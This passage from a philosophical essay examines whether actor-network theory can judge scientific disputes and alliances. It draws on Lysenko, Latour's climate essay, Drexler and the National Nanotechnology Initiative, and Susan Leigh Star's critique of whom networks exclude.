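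The other half of the rule gets less attention. Once scientists stop disagreeing, Latour tells the analyst to become as much of a realist as they are, and to stop talking about interpretation and bias. His followers may therefore say flatly that N-rays do not exist. He gives a practical reason, that disputing what no scientist disputes takes more resources than an ordinary citizen has, even one who studies science for a living, and does not argue that scientists who agree are likely to be right.

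### What a strong alliance proves

If nature cannot explain why one claim beats another, something else must. Latour's explanation is the *trial of strength*, a test in which a claim or an alliance holds or gives way. He writes that reality is what resists such trials. For him, a new object is real when no dissenter can alter its shape, "at least for as long as the trials of strength are not modified".

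Reality in this sense comes in degrees. In June 1897 Rudolf Diesel presented his engine to the public, with a patent, prototypes and two large engineering firms behind it. The engine kept stalling and breaking, and one after another the companies that had bought the prototypes returned them and asked for a refund. Latour says that by 1899 the engine had become less real. It became more real again around 1908, when MAN, one of the original firms, had modified it enough to sell it as ordinary equipment.

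This works quite well for engines, because an engine that nobody can keep running is hardly an engine yet, but it works less well for findings. The anthropologist Margaret Mead reported from Samoa in the 1920s that culture, not biology, decided whether adolescent girls went through a crisis. Her teacher Franz Boas was fighting the eugenicists, and he and his allies cited her report whenever they needed a counterexample. Latour says each use made it more of a fact. Decades later Derek Freeman attacked the report, and sociobiologists, who found it irritating, gave him access to their publishers and media contacts. Latour explains well why Mead's claim stood for so long and then weakened, but he deliberately doesn't tell the reader what adolescence in Samoa was like. In a passage that Kuukkanen quotes in *Demystification of early Latour*, Latour wants to know where such pathways lead and how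 many people travel along them, "not if they are wrong or right".

Latour does not think that all claims are equal. He devotes part of the book to relativists, who defend every group that scientists accuse of irrationality, and he complains that they leave the most interesting thing unexplained. A few thousand meteorologists can announce that a summer everybody found hot was 0.01 degrees above average, and their figure goes into the record while billions of contrary opinions are disregarded. For Latour, the difference between the two sides is real and lies in how many things each has tied to its claim and how firmly.

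In her 1990 review of the book, "Surely You Are Joking, Monsieur Latour!", Olga Amsterdamska objected to a picture of science in which strength alone decides which claims prevail. Latour's definition of reality as whatever resists attempts to change it gives one reason to object. A dissenter may be unable to alter a claim because her experiments keep failing, because she has no money for a laboratory, or because she is in prison. In each case the claim has resisted. Latour can answer that a careful description will list the prison and the failed experiments separately, and it should. But his definition gives no reason to treat the failed experiments as a better ground for believing the claim than the prison.

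The historian John Schuster (1989), in *Bruno's (No History Required) Tour of the Past*, thought Latour's account was circular. Latour says that facts are hard because they have won. Yet in the encounters he describes, the contestants seem to see at once whose facts are harder, and the weaker side gives in. If they can see hardness before either side has won, something other than victory must produce it, but if "harder" only means "victorious", saying that the harder facts won is a tautology.

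Schuster offers two awkward cases. By Latour's own reckoning the French physiologist Claude Bernard was poor at building alliances, but his findings lasted very well among physiologists. Galileo worked hard on the Vatican and got the condemnation of Copernicanism in 1616, followed by his own trial. His books meanwhile reached a wide lay readership that he had made no plans for, including Descartes, Hobbes and Gassendi, and Schuster thinks their conversion decided the matter in the long run. Latour could reply that these readers were Galileo's allies whether or not he recruited them. That would save the theory, but only by letting "ally" mean anyone who ended up agreeing, which is the circularity Schuster complained of. (Schuster's own moral is not that the truth wins in the end. He wants historians to study the communities in which people judged the claims.)

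Philosophers tended to make a blunter complaint. In *Latour's Prosaic Science*, James Robert Brown (1991) counted Latour among the anti-realists who think that people make facts. Kuukkanen defends Latour, I think rightly on the narrow point, by going back to *Laboratory Life*, where Latour and Woolgar defined a fact as a statement that has lost its qualifications and any trace of its author. "Guillemin's group suggests that the sequence may be this" becomes "the sequence is this". If that is a fact, scientists obviously make facts, because people make statements. But someone who uses "fact" for a statement that everyone accepts needs another word when everyone accepts something false, and Latour's early vocabulary does not have one.

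In a note, Brown quotes a more useful remark from a colleague, who accuses Latour of conflating how experts certify a belief with how it spreads through the population. Separating the two lets us ask whether a belief spread because competent people had tested it or for some other reason, which is hard to ask within Latour's account.

Schaffer seems to make the opposite charge against the Pasteur book. He thought Latour described the microbes as behaving just as Pasteur said they did, which makes Latour sound too much like a realist. If Schaffer is right, Latour broke his own third rule by using the outcome of the dispute to tell its story. Latour's stated doctrine, as Kuukkanen reports, was that Pasteur's "microbe" existed only for a time, until later scientists broke it up into other things. Demeulenaere and Lallier, rereading the book in French, argue that scholars who cite it while treating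 microbes as a fixed kind of thing are at odds with it. But a historian can believe that the microbe was temporary and still narrate the experiments in Pasteur's terms, which is what Schaffer objected to.

### Lysenko and the crops

The Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko is the hardest case for a theory of alliances, because he won nearly all of them and was wrong. He rejected Mendelian genetics and held that growers could change a plant's heredity by changing its growing conditions. After 1935, as Kuukkanen recounts, his theory became the official application of dialectical materialism to biology. He had Stalin's support, large areas of land for experiments and a place in the collectivisation of farming. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, died in prison in 1943. Between 1950 and 1955, nearly every issue of the journal *Agrobiologia* carried reports of one plant turning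 into another, such as wheat into rye, peas into vetch, or firs into pines. Lysenko's biology lasted until the mid-1960s and then collapsed quickly.

In such cases, Latour advises looking for the place where somebody has punctured the network, and adds, "I bet you will always find it". Kuukkanen considers the candidates and rejects them. Stalin's death in 1953 did not puncture Lysenko's network, because Khrushchev continued to support him. Western geneticists had little direct contact with Soviet farming, so it sounds contrived to say that their network overpowered his. His opponents were not better negotiators either, since Lysenko was a master of negotiation.

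Kuukkanen's argument is too hasty about Lysenko's fall. Khrushchev fell in October 1964 and Lysenko lost his position within months, so the loss of a patron does explain the timing rather well. This makes ANT seem more useful for explaining Lysenko's fall but less useful for judging who was right. If Lysenko fell because Khrushchev did, he might have prevailed for another decade had Khrushchev stayed in power, and his claim that wheat could turn into rye would still have been false.

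A better answer for ANT is that the crops resisted. In ANT, plants are actants just as people are, and Lysenko had enlisted the Party but not the wheat. By Latour's own measure, a claim with the whole government behind it but no cooperation from the plants has a weak alliance. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that ANT counts only human allies.

If Lysenko failed to win over the wheat, Kuukkanen asks, what did he do wrong? The natural reply is that he had false beliefs about wheat and tested them badly, but this reply uses the notions of right and wrong that Latour wanted to do without. Kuukkanen claims only that an explanation which stops at "the network shrank" is incomplete. He does not claim that success proves a theory true, since many successful theories have turned out false. The question of who reports that the wheat resisted also brings back the credentials dilemma.

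The answer's timing is a bigger problem than its incompleteness. Lysenko's alliance held for about thirty years. An official deciding which seed to sow in 1950 needed to know then whether the theory was true, and Lysenko kept passing the trials that the official could see, in the journals and at the academies. Wheat responded no better to Lysenko's methods in 1950 than in 1965, but by 1965 people could say so in public. An analyst can say with confidence that "the crops resisted" only after somebody else has established it.

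Some failures happen only once. A dam may hold for forty years and then give way in a single flood. Until then it has withstood every trial by the river, and by Latour's definition its strength is as real as anything can be. An engineer who had calculated that the spillway was too small would have been right the whole time, even if she had lost every argument about it. Latour could say that her calculation was also a trial, and that the dam failed it. But his definition gives no reason to trust her trial over the river's forty years of trials. Hydraulics gives engineers a reason, and the people living downstream need them to act on it before the flood.

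A single failure can also be hard to interpret. The scallop researchers had several possible explanations for their empty nets, and a bad harvest can come from drought, poor storage or late sowing. Agronomists address this by sowing treated and untreated seed side by side in the same field. That comparison is stronger evidence than a hundred enthusiastic reports from farm managers, because a useless treatment would probably fail it, whereas the managers would have sent their reports anyway. Surviving a trial supports a claim only to the extent that a false claim would have been likely to fail. Latour does not attach this condition to his trials, though it is what connects prevailing with being right.

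The other half of Latour's third rule, that analysts should be realists wherever scientists no longer dispute the facts, has a similar problem. In 1948 the Soviet authorities suppressed the teaching of genetics, and open disagreement among the country's biologists nearly ceased. An analyst who followed the rule literally in Moscow in 1950 would have accepted Lysenkoism. Latour would surely have refused, and he could easily have justified this by counting the geneticists abroad and those who had been frightened into silence as dissenters. But counting their dissent and dismissing agreement made under threat requires a judgement about how scientists ought to reach agreement. The third rule contains no such judgement, although Latour later proposed a standard for good science that might supply one.

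In 1999 Latour moved some way towards his critics' position. In a passage Kuukkanen quotes, he wrote that we can say Pasteur was right and Pouchet wrong, provided we also describe "the institutional mechanisms that are still at work to maintain the asymmetry" between them. That seems a reasonable thing to ask of a historian. But strong institutional mechanisms also supported Lysenko in 1950, and he was wrong, so describing such mechanisms doesn't show who is right.

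### The critics' own neutrality

Bloor, the most systematic of ANT's opponents in the sociology of science, does not supply the missing standard either. His 1999 essay "Anti-Latour" discusses Lysenko to defend his own symmetry about truth, which requires the sociologist to explain the Mendelian's belief as well as the Lysenkoist's, by the same types of cause. According to Kuukkanen, Bloor remarks that Mendelians and Lysenkoists were both engaged with nature, in two different ways. Both camps had contact with real plants, so that contact cannot by itself explain why they came to believe different things.

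Bloor instead objected that Latour had misdescribed the strong programme as an attempt to explain nature by society. Bloor wanted to explain what people believe about nature, and he was willing to count plants and microbes among the causes of those beliefs. Kuukkanen confirms that Bloor gives both social and non-social factors a role and thinks analysts can tell them apart. In *For Bloor and Beyond*, Latour (1998) replied that his Paris group owed Bloor a great deal but could not keep his approach intact because it rested on an impossible definition of the social world.

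Bloor separates plants from beliefs about plants, so he can easily say that most of a country's official biologists believed something false, which is awkward to say in the vocabulary of *Science in Action*. But his rule forbids him to use the falsehood of a belief to explain why people held it, and it gives him no way to show that the belief was false. If someone had asked him in 1950 whether to trust Lysenko, he would have had to consult a geneticist like anyone else.

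Collins makes this point most explicitly, using the example of the Catholic Mass. Many people in the south of Ireland believe that the bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ, while many in the north believe that they only represent them. A sociologist explains both beliefs by upbringing. Collins points out that the symmetrical view "simply has nothing to say" about whether both groups are wrong or one of them is right, because a belief that somebody got from their parents may still be true.

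He calls this stance *methodological relativism*. The analyst works as though the natural world had no influence on what people come to believe about it, without claiming that this is true. He defends it mainly as a safeguard, because analysts who are allowed to declare one side right tend to pick the side they grew up with and then feel excused from explaining why people believed it. This is a real danger in the Lysenko case, since most Western historians learned Mendel at school and can easily treat Soviet biology as a delusion in need of explanation while taking their own textbook for granted. Neutrality is a good corrective when the task is to explain, but the official had to choose seed.

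Collins is also scornful of philosophers who take it on themselves to throw subjects such as parapsychology out of science before scientists have finished arguing. He could not argue against an analyst who waits for near-uniform agreement, a position close to Latour's advice to be a realist about settled science. Both let the scientists' consensus stand in for the truth once the dispute is over, and neither offers a test for whether a particular consensus deserves it. So someone who gives up ANT for SSK because ANT provides no judgment of who was right gains nothing in that respect.

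Still, their neutrality is a rule only for sociologists. Geneticists outside the Soviet Union judged from breeding experiments that Lysenko was wrong while he was at the height of his power. In 1950, biology did have the standard that the first premise requires, but the side that was prevailing had suppressed it.

### Latour's second thoughts

Early in 2003 Latour read a *New York Times* editorial about Frank Luntz, a Republican strategist. Luntz had conceded that the scientific debate on global warming was closing against his side, but advised his clients to keep making "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". Latour (2004) admits in *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam* that this troubled him. He had spent years showing the lack of certainty in the making of facts, to free the public, as he saw it, from claims that experts had passed off as natural too soon. Now people he regarded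 as dangerous were using the same argument against evidence "that could save our lives". He asks whether he was wrong to help found science studies, and why he finds it so hard to state flatly that global warming is real.

The essay is not quite the recantation that readers have often taken it for. Latour says that he does not regret his work or mean to give up constructivism. He compares himself to an officer who checks his equipment because the threats have changed, which does not imply that the equipment was bad to begin with. He does admit to a narrower mistake, which was believing that the only effective way to criticise a fact was to turn away from it and study the conditions that made it possible. He now thinks that the aim should always have been to get closer to facts. He had said something similar a few years earlier in *Do You Believe in Reality*, where he insisted that science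 studies had added reality to science and withdrawn none.

The essay is weak evidence that ANT did any harm. Luntz did not need Latour's work to see that doubt is useful, and the only link Latour draws between science studies and the memo is a resemblance between their arguments. The essay matters for the first premise because Latour, almost in passing, calls the dispute over global warming an "artificially maintained" controversy.

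Under Latour's 1987 rule, an analyst should be a relativist while a controversy lasts and a realist once it is over. Luntz's plan was to keep the controversy over climate going, so an analyst who simply followed the actors would have had to treat the question as open for as long as someone was willing to pay for the disagreement. Latour could call the controversy artificial only because he had a view about which disagreements are genuine. Luntz's memo was good evidence for that view, and tracing who says what to whom, and why, is the sort of work that turns up such memos. But the memo shows only that Luntz was stalling, and Latour had to take the climatologists' word that there was a fact to stall over.

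## Whether an agenda has a fixed identity that can be betrayed

ANT casts doubt even on the charge's second premise, that judging a translation requires a baseline. According to Callon and Law, people's interests take shape while others are recruiting them, so they may have no settled aim at the start. Law later added that every translation betrays what it translates.

### Interests made during enrolment

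Around 1980, sociologists of science were arguing about interests. Barry Barnes, of the Edinburgh school, explained scientists' beliefs partly by the interests of the groups they belonged to. Woolgar objected that sociologists who did this took the interests for granted. In a 1982 article, "On Interests and their Transformation", Callon and Law recommended a third approach, in which analysts study how people in a dispute attribute interests to one another instead of treating interests as background causes of what people do. In their view, someone who says what another party's interests are is trying to define that party and hold it to a role, and some of these attempts change what the party wants.

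In Callon's example from the French car industry, the state electricity company, EDF, announced that electric vehicles would inevitably arrive by the end of the twentieth century. Callon asks what the carmaker Renault's interests were at that moment, and whom anyone could have asked to find out. In a note referring to the 1982 article, he adds that the actors' identities are also open to question, as is whether interests motivate them at all.

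Some of Latour's cases support the view that an agenda has no fixed identity. George Eastman first sold photographic plates to a few well-equipped amateurs, and then decided that everyone between the ages of 6 and 96 might want to take pictures. No such group existed before he set out to sell it cameras, so it had no earlier interest he could have served or betrayed. In the early 1940s, American generals told the physicist Leo Szilard that a new weapon takes a generation to develop. Szilard asked how they would win if the Germans got an atomic bomb first. The generals still wanted to win the war, but winning now required physicists.

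These cases show that interests change during enrolment and sometimes first appear there, but they don't rule out comparing interests over time. The generals had one view before they listened to Szilard and another afterwards, and a historian can date both. People can also betray something they made by negotiation, as when one party breaks a contract that exists only because both bargained over it. Callon and Law's rule concerns causes, so it doesn't stop someone judging an alliance from using an interest as a standard, without claiming that it caused anything.

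Their argument does undermine the assumption that an agenda's earliest statement is the true one and everything later is drift. If the agenda was still taking shape when the allies arrived, its first version has no special authority.

Callon and Law (1997), in *After the individual in society*, go further and treat any entity as equivalent to the network of varied elements that make it up. On a strict reading, an agenda with a new funder is a new agenda, and nothing persists through the change that could have become better or worse. ANT researchers do not usually adopt this reading, because they want to say that something changed as it travelled, which assumes that it is in some sense still the same thing.

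### If every translation betrays

Law (1997), in *Traduction/Trahison*, takes his main example from a study by Madeleine Akrich. Swedish sawmills had a machine that pressed forest waste into briquettes, which industry burned as fuel. Nicaragua was short of fuel, so the two countries tried the machine there. The Nicaraguan forests were remote and held by the Contra rebels, so the project used cotton stalks instead. It then needed a new machine to pull up and bale the stalks, and warehouses to store them, since the cotton harvest supplied waste for only 90 days a year. Local industry's boilers could not burn the briquettes, but bakers liked them and kept buying them as the price rose. Law says the machine in Nicaragua was in one sense the same as the Swedish one and in another sense different. He concludes that fidelity is impossible, because "all representation also betrays its object".

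In the scallop study, Callon used "betrayal" to mean that allies deserted the people who spoke for them. Law uses it to mean that whoever represents something misrepresents it. In ordinary speech, betrayal also implies that someone owed loyalty. Nobody owed loyalty to a briquette press, so it is unusual to say that one was betrayed. If every translation betrays in Law's sense, calling a translation a betrayal does not help to tell bad translations from good ones.

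Law accepts this and applies it to ANT itself. The theory changed as it moved from Paris to Lancaster, Maastricht and elsewhere, until it had dissolved into other ways of working. Law recommends it "because it has betrayed itself". He approves of the change because it was honest and rigorous and made new kinds of description possible. These reasons do not follow from the fact that the theory changed, and someone who preferred the Paris version could accept all of Law's history and still call the change a decline.

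Perhaps every translation betrays the original agenda to some degree, and a bad one betrays it a lot. Latour has the beginnings of a scale for this, a diagram with an axis for the distance from someone's original interest. One of his examples is a French newspaper column from 1871, after the country's defeat by Prussia. The columnist started from the reader's wish for revenge. He argued that the Germans had won because their soldiers were healthier, that the soldiers were healthier because German science was better, and that the science was better because it had more money. Since the French Assembly was cutting science funding, he concluded that a reader who had been ready to pick up a rifle should write to his representative instead. Each step is small, but together they take the reader a considerable distance from his original interest.

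Latour writes that "there is no accepted standard for measuring detours", because the parties negotiate how long a detour may be. The engineering firm MAN began to worry about Diesel's engine after only a few years, but private medical foundations kept paying for Ernest Lawrence's huge accelerators at Berkeley, which he presented as radiation sources for cancer therapy while using them to advance particle physics.

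Even if there were a unit for measuring distance, distance would be a poor measure of harm. Most people would say it is better that the reader writes a letter instead of marching on Alsace. In Nicaragua the project changed its raw material, its season and its customers, and it succeeded. Its worst setback came from a small change. The new machine packed the stalks less tightly than the experimental one had, which let in air. A beetle that usually feeds inside bamboo then hollowed out the stalks in storage, and they turned to powder in the shredder.

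We can speak of degrees of betrayal only once we have said what is changing and why it matters. One possible answer is the terms on which an ally joined. Latour describes such arrangements as a sort of implicit contract that the detour will be short and the ally will return to its own road. MAN could complain that Diesel had broken these terms, and an analyst can record both the terms and the complaint.

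This works less well for Latour's most skilful translators, who keep others from noticing the detour. He describes a large company whose directors wanted more efficient cars. Its researchers persuaded them that this required fuel cells, that fuel cells required an understanding of electrodes, and that electrodes were so complex that someone should study a single pore. The directors supported research on one pore and never felt that they had been diverted from their goal. An analyst who waits for complaints will find a broken agreement at MAN and none here, though the directors may have been the ones who were misled.

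### Four baselines for an invented field

Suppose a field has 20 researchers, all working on question A. It allies with a large funder that has broader concerns and grows to 120 researchers, 30 of whom work on A. The share of the field working on A has fallen from 100% to 25%, but the number of people working on it has risen by half.

One baseline is what the founders said they wanted. If they wanted a field devoted to A, the field has lost three quarters of its focus, but if they wanted as many people as possible working on A, they have gained ten people. Founding statements often don't show which aim the founders had, because the two were the same in practice while everyone worked on A. Founders may also disagree with their successors about the original aim. At a meeting of German naval architects in 1912, Diesel maintained that the engines then in use were his own invention and that others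 had merely developed it. Several colleagues answered that the engines were at best weakly related to his patent. This baseline also counts the correction of a founder's mistake as a loss. Diesel's original principle required combustion at constant temperature, and the engine that he and MAN's engineers managed to build did not follow it.

Another option is to ask the present members, who know things that the founders did not. But 90 of the 120 work on something other than A, and most of them joined because of the alliance. They would probably approve of it, though the alliance would have partly produced that approval. Anyone who left in protest would not be asked. The members may also have no single view to report. Law describes Vicky Singleton's study of the British cervical screening programme, in which family doctors told women that the test was simple and the laboratory reliable, while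 knowing that the test could hurt and that reading the samples took uncertain judgement. Singleton thought that this ambivalence made the programme stronger, but it would make a poll of the doctors about the programme's true purpose hard to interpret.

A third baseline is what would have happened without the alliance. If 40 people would have been working on A by now, the alliance left A with ten fewer researchers, even though the number rose from 20 to 30. If A would have stayed at 20, the alliance added ten. Someone deciding whether to accept an ally usually needs this comparison most, but nobody can observe how many people would have worked on A without the alliance. That number has to be estimated, perhaps from how fast the field was growing before or from similar fields that turned such allies down, and supporters and opponents of the alliance will tend to estimate it differently. The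 comparison also doesn't show whether it is good to have more people working on A.

Finally, we can look at the effect on the problem itself. Suppose the 30 researchers now work at half their former effectiveness, perhaps because the funder prefers safe projects. A then has the equivalent of 15 researchers, five fewer than it started with.

| Comparison | Before, or without the alliance | After | Change |
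|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the field working on A | 100% | 25% | down 75 points |
| Researchers on A, compared with the start | 20 | 30 | up 10 |
| Researchers on A, compared with no alliance | 40 | 30 | down 10 |
| Effective researchers on A, compared with the start | 20 | 15 | down 5 |
| Effective researchers on A, compared with no alliance | 40 | 15 | down 25 |

The last row assumes that the hypothetical 40 would have worked at full effectiveness. Even if they had, the figures measure effort, and A presumably mattered because of some larger problem that the other 90 researchers may also be helping to solve. If each of them contributes a fraction *x* of what one of the original researchers did, the field's total contribution is 15 + 90*x*, which exceeds the original 20 if *x* is greater than 1/18 (about 6%) and the hypothetical 40 if *x* is greater than about 28%. The verdict could therefore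 depend on *x*, which nobody has measured. Judging by effects also ignores how people achieved them, so an alliance that deceived the founders but solved the problem would count as a complete success.

A good actor-network study would record the 20, the 120 and the 30. It would probably also go beyond a headcount and trace how people came to classify projects as work on A, since the figure of 30 depends on that. If a critic claimed that A would have reached 40, the analyst could report the claim and who disputed it, but could not adopt it just by following the actors, because none of them lived through that history. Nor could the analyst adopt the claim of halved effectiveness this way, because it requires a standard for progress on A. ANT gives no reason to prefer the 25% share to the count of 30, or either of them to the shortfall of ten from the critic's 40.

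Callon and Law's view of interests is mainly a problem for the first two baselines, which depend on whose version of the agenda is authoritative. The other two do not need the agenda to have a fixed identity. We can ask whether more people would have worked on A, or whether the larger problem shrank, without deciding whether today's field is still the same field. Only the question has to stay fixed, and the person judging can choose it but has to defend the choice.

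### Nanotechnology as a hijacked agenda or a shared name

The American engineer Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined molecular machines that would build things by placing atoms precisely, which he and others later called molecular manufacturing. In 2000 the US government established the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which covers the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. Carbon nanotubes and scanning tunnelling microscopes both count as nanotechnology in this broad sense, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy notes, but neither can manufacture large structures to order.

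The initiative has been a success by most budgetary measures. Its cumulative funding had passed $45 billion by the 2025 budget request, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *NNCO Releases NNI Supplement to President Biden's 2025 Budget*. The Foresight Institute's *An overview of nanotechnology* puts the large majority of NNI support outside the kind of manufacturing that Drexler had in mind. (Drexler co-founded the institute, so it is a party to the dispute, but few people contest this point.)

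Drexler himself thinks that others took over his agenda. Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, traces the vision of building things atom by atom to a 1959 lecture on very small machines by the physicist Richard Feynman. He argues that the broad definition of nanotechnology let specialists from many fields attach Feynman's glamour to unrelated research. He says their funding coalition then obscured the original vision, partly because they feared that public worry about its dangers would threaten their grants.

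The best evidence for this reading is a change in the wording of a 2003 bill before Congress passed it. Adam Keiper, in *The New Atlantis* (2004), reports that one version called for a study of the technical merits of molecular manufacturing, with a timeline and a research agenda if possible. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) instead ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. Keiper complained that this question already had an answer, and he was largely right. As the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) notes, factories make semi-permeable membranes by self-assembly every day. According to Keiper, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, the industry's trade body, admitted that the Alliance had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study.

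The Act authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. It also ordered a study of standards for developing nanotechnology responsibly, and listed "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices" as the first topic. Strangely, Congress wanted advice on controlling the sort of machine Drexler had warned about, even though it had already dropped the question of whether his programme was worth pursuing.

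Keiper also argues that legislators thought they were funding Drexler's version, but his evidence for this is weaker. He quotes speeches by two congressmen, which are not enough to show what most members of Congress believed. One spoke of moving to "an age of self-replication", which does sound like Drexler. The other called for long-term and sometimes high-risk research, which could describe almost any basic science.

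The physicist Richard Jones rejects the whole story in *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a post on his blog, Soft Machines. He sees Feynman's lecture as a set of loosely connected ideas about control at small scales, not a coherent vision that anyone could inherit or steal. Some of these ideas had already been realised in ordinary electronics. He credits Drexler with more originality than Drexler's own supporters do, but adds that Drexler's programme had changed too. It began with the protein machines of living cells, became known for simulated gears and cogs, and by 2010 had returned to biology, with DNA structures as the model.

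Materials scientists had also long worked in this area. The historian Patrick McCray, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *A brief history of nanotechnology*, traces the research base to investments in physics, chemistry and materials science from the 1950s onward. On this reading, the materials scientists continued their existing work and adopted a popular name for it.

Using the founders' aims as the baseline leads to opposite conclusions about the loss, depending on who counts as a founder. If Drexler is the founder, the loss was almost total. Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis in 2010 that none of the federal research money had gone to the kind of nanotechnology Drexler proposed. But the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had coined the term "nano-technology" in 1974 to describe precise semiconductor processes, so by that chronology Drexler was the first to appropriate the word. The Foresight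 Institute acknowledges Taniguchi's earlier use, yet still describes molecular manufacturing as the original meaning and says that researchers and funders later "appropriated" the word.

Asking the present members does not help either, because whether they belong to one field depends on the definition they are disputing. The institute still works on Drexler's programme, while the Alliance's president, F. Mark Modzelewski, dismissed the ideas of Drexler and his supporters as "comic relief".

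Comparing the alliance with no alliance raises two questions that both sides tend to treat as one. The first is whether the materials researchers would have received their billions without Drexler's vision. Keiper thinks not, and the vision surely helped politically. But the National Research Council explains that the NNI coordinates federal agencies' research and does not award grants itself, so the agencies would probably have paid for some of the same work under other names.

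A charge of betrayal depends on the other question, whether Drexler's programme would have done better without the initiative. It is not obvious that the programme had much to lose. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found only a few small non-profit organisations working explicitly on the subject, but it also found active research in fields that might make such manufacturing possible, including DNA nanotechnology and scanning probe microscopy. Jones had no doubt that the NNI had paid for some of the microscope work. Drexler's programme may therefore have had almost no researchers of its own while many others were developing tools it would need.

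Budget records will not show how many grants helped Drexler's programme. *NNI Publishes Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) lists the categories in which the initiative reports its spending, such as foundational research, infrastructure and education. A grant that helped the programme and one that improved stain-resistant trousers could appear under the same heading. An actor-network study could explain well how officials came to count the money this way, but it would not supply the missing figure.

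The effect on the problem depends on whether molecular manufacturing can work. If it can't, the materials scientists took nothing of value from Drexler's programme except a name, but if it can, the delay may have been a serious loss. Despite the changed wording in the Act, the National Research Council examined molecular manufacturing in 2006. It concluded, in a paragraph reprinted in *Molecular manufacturing* (2010), that the attainable speeds, error rates and efficiencies "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The council recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory.

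The hijacking story therefore claims too much, because it assumes that the money and the field were originally Drexler's. A narrower complaint is better supported and doesn't depend on who owned the word "nanotechnology". A trade body lobbied against a study of whether a rival programme had technical merit. The council examined the question anyway and asked for experiments, but according to Keiper, no agency had paid for them by 2010.

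## Who bears the costs: power, exclusion and the difference between people and things

The complaint about the NanoBusiness Alliance's lobbying assumes that the lobbying treated somebody unfairly. It therefore relies on the third premise of the charge against ANT, that judging a translation requires an account of who can be wronged. Smashing a hydraulic door closer wrongs its owner but not the closer, whereas bargaining away a fisherman's winter catch without asking him wrongs the fisherman himself. ANT does not mark this difference because it uses the same vocabulary for people and things.

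Anyone judging a translation has to decide which participants can bear its costs, even though people disagree about the answer. Some would include the starfish along with the fisherman, and a few would add AI models.

In *A Sociology of Monsters*, a collection of essays on technology and power that he edited, Law (1991) keeps the moral distinction between people and things but does not want it to play the same role in explanations. He says he is thoroughly committed to Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must never injure human beings. He also points out that nobody gets through a week without machines, so an explanation of what people do has to include them. These views are consistent, just as a coroner can list both the gunman and the bullet among the causes of a death although only the gunman will stand trial.

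However, Law offers the commitment as his own and doesn't derive it from ANT. He also blurs it almost at once by calling the habit of treating machines as second-class citizens "speciesism" and suggesting that it may hurt us as much as it hurts the machines. If he means that literally, he now counts machines among those who can be hurt. If he means it figuratively, readers have to work out which of the injuries he mentions are real.

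### Onions at McDonald's

The best-known argument about whom ANT leaves out, by the American sociologist Susan Leigh Star, is in the same collection. Star was allergic to raw and partly cooked onions. Late for a meeting, she ordered a hamburger without onions at a McDonald's. It took 45 minutes, while the people around her got their food almost immediately. Some months later she tried again with friends, who had finished eating by the time hers arrived. After that she ordered what everybody else ordered and scraped the onions off with a plastic knife.

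McDonald's is a good example of successful enrolment, and Law wrote about it as one in 1984. Its standard hamburger makes lunch predictable for most customers, but for Star it was "a source of chaos and trouble", and she did the work of coping with it herself. She concludes that a network is stable only for members of the community that makes and uses it, and that its public stability often involves private suffering for those who don't fit.

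Star thinks such costs can even appear unrecognised in a company's own accounts. Economists at the time were puzzled that firms often became less productive after buying expensive information technology. Her explanation is that if nobody counts the work people do to make a system usable, that work will show up only as a fall in productivity. She gives no figures, so this remains a plausible guess.

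Star's argument has three premises: standards fit some people better than others, the people they don't fit do extra work or go without, and ANT researchers usually tell the story from the builder's point of view, where that work is hard to see. Only the third is about ANT, and it describes a habit of its researchers. Latour had meant to share Pasteur's credit with hygienists and microbes, but Star thought that stories built around a leader like Pasteur still hide the work of his technicians, secretaries and wife.

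Generalised symmetry plays almost no part in this. Star was happy to see people and machines mixed together, and credited Callon and Latour with a new way of analysing technology. What bothered her was a remark in Latour's essay on the door closer. He wrote that it does its job well if you "put aside maintenance and the few sectors of population" that it discriminates against, and she answered that there was no analytic reason to put them aside. (This is a little unfair. Latour was imitating a technologist, and it was he who had pointed out that the closer discriminates.)

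Star also reports Latour's reply that describing people and things in the same terms does not mean ignoring differences in who has access or what they experience. This answers the charge that ANT denies such differences, but it does not answer Star's question about where a study should begin. She suggested beginning with who benefits. A researcher who assumes no differences in advance may still never meet the people who could point them out.

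Law conceded most of this. His example was the historian Thomas Hughes, who had followed Thomas Edison through the politics, economics and engineering of early electric power. Law noted that such a study tends to miss whatever its subject does not care about, and he doubted that Edison cared much about gender. ANT researchers did try to show that their heroes' greatness was the product of an alliance, but Law thought their sample was skewed because they nearly always chose great men. He thought researchers could fix this by studying victims as well as heroes.

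In *On recalling ANT*, Latour (1999) replied to both the charge of managerialism and its apparent opposite. Some critics, he says, accused ANT of celebrating a domineering, "hairy gorilla-like" actor, while others accused it of dissolving humanity into a field of forces without morality. He thinks both are mistaken, because in ANT an actor's actions, intentions, subjectivity and even morality come from whatever it is connected to. This is a good answer to the accusation of hero worship, but it doesn't solve Law's sampling problem, since a researcher can attribute Pasteur's actions to his network of allies without studying anyone he put out of business.

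Latour makes a more useful concession in the same essay. He admits that ANT's own terms had got in the way of letting actors describe their world, and that its vocabulary was "not poor enough". A study of McDonald's in a poorer vocabulary would replace "enrolment" with Star's own words for what happened when her lunch arrived, but the researcher would still have to think of asking her.

Latour's only comment on morality is that it may turn out to be abundant in ANT if we treat it as something that circulates. It could be interesting to trace, for example, how fishermen came to feel that scallops sown by researchers were theirs to take. This would explain where their sense of entitlement came from, but leave open whether they were entitled.

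### Consequences and people without a voice

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, made a broader complaint in "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty" (1993). He thought sociologists of technology explained in detail how a device took shape and then lost interest in what it did to people. In his view, they studied the groups that helped shape it, so they missed those who had no say but had to live with the result. They also missed the choices that nobody had been allowed to raise, and they would not say whether any of it was good or bad.

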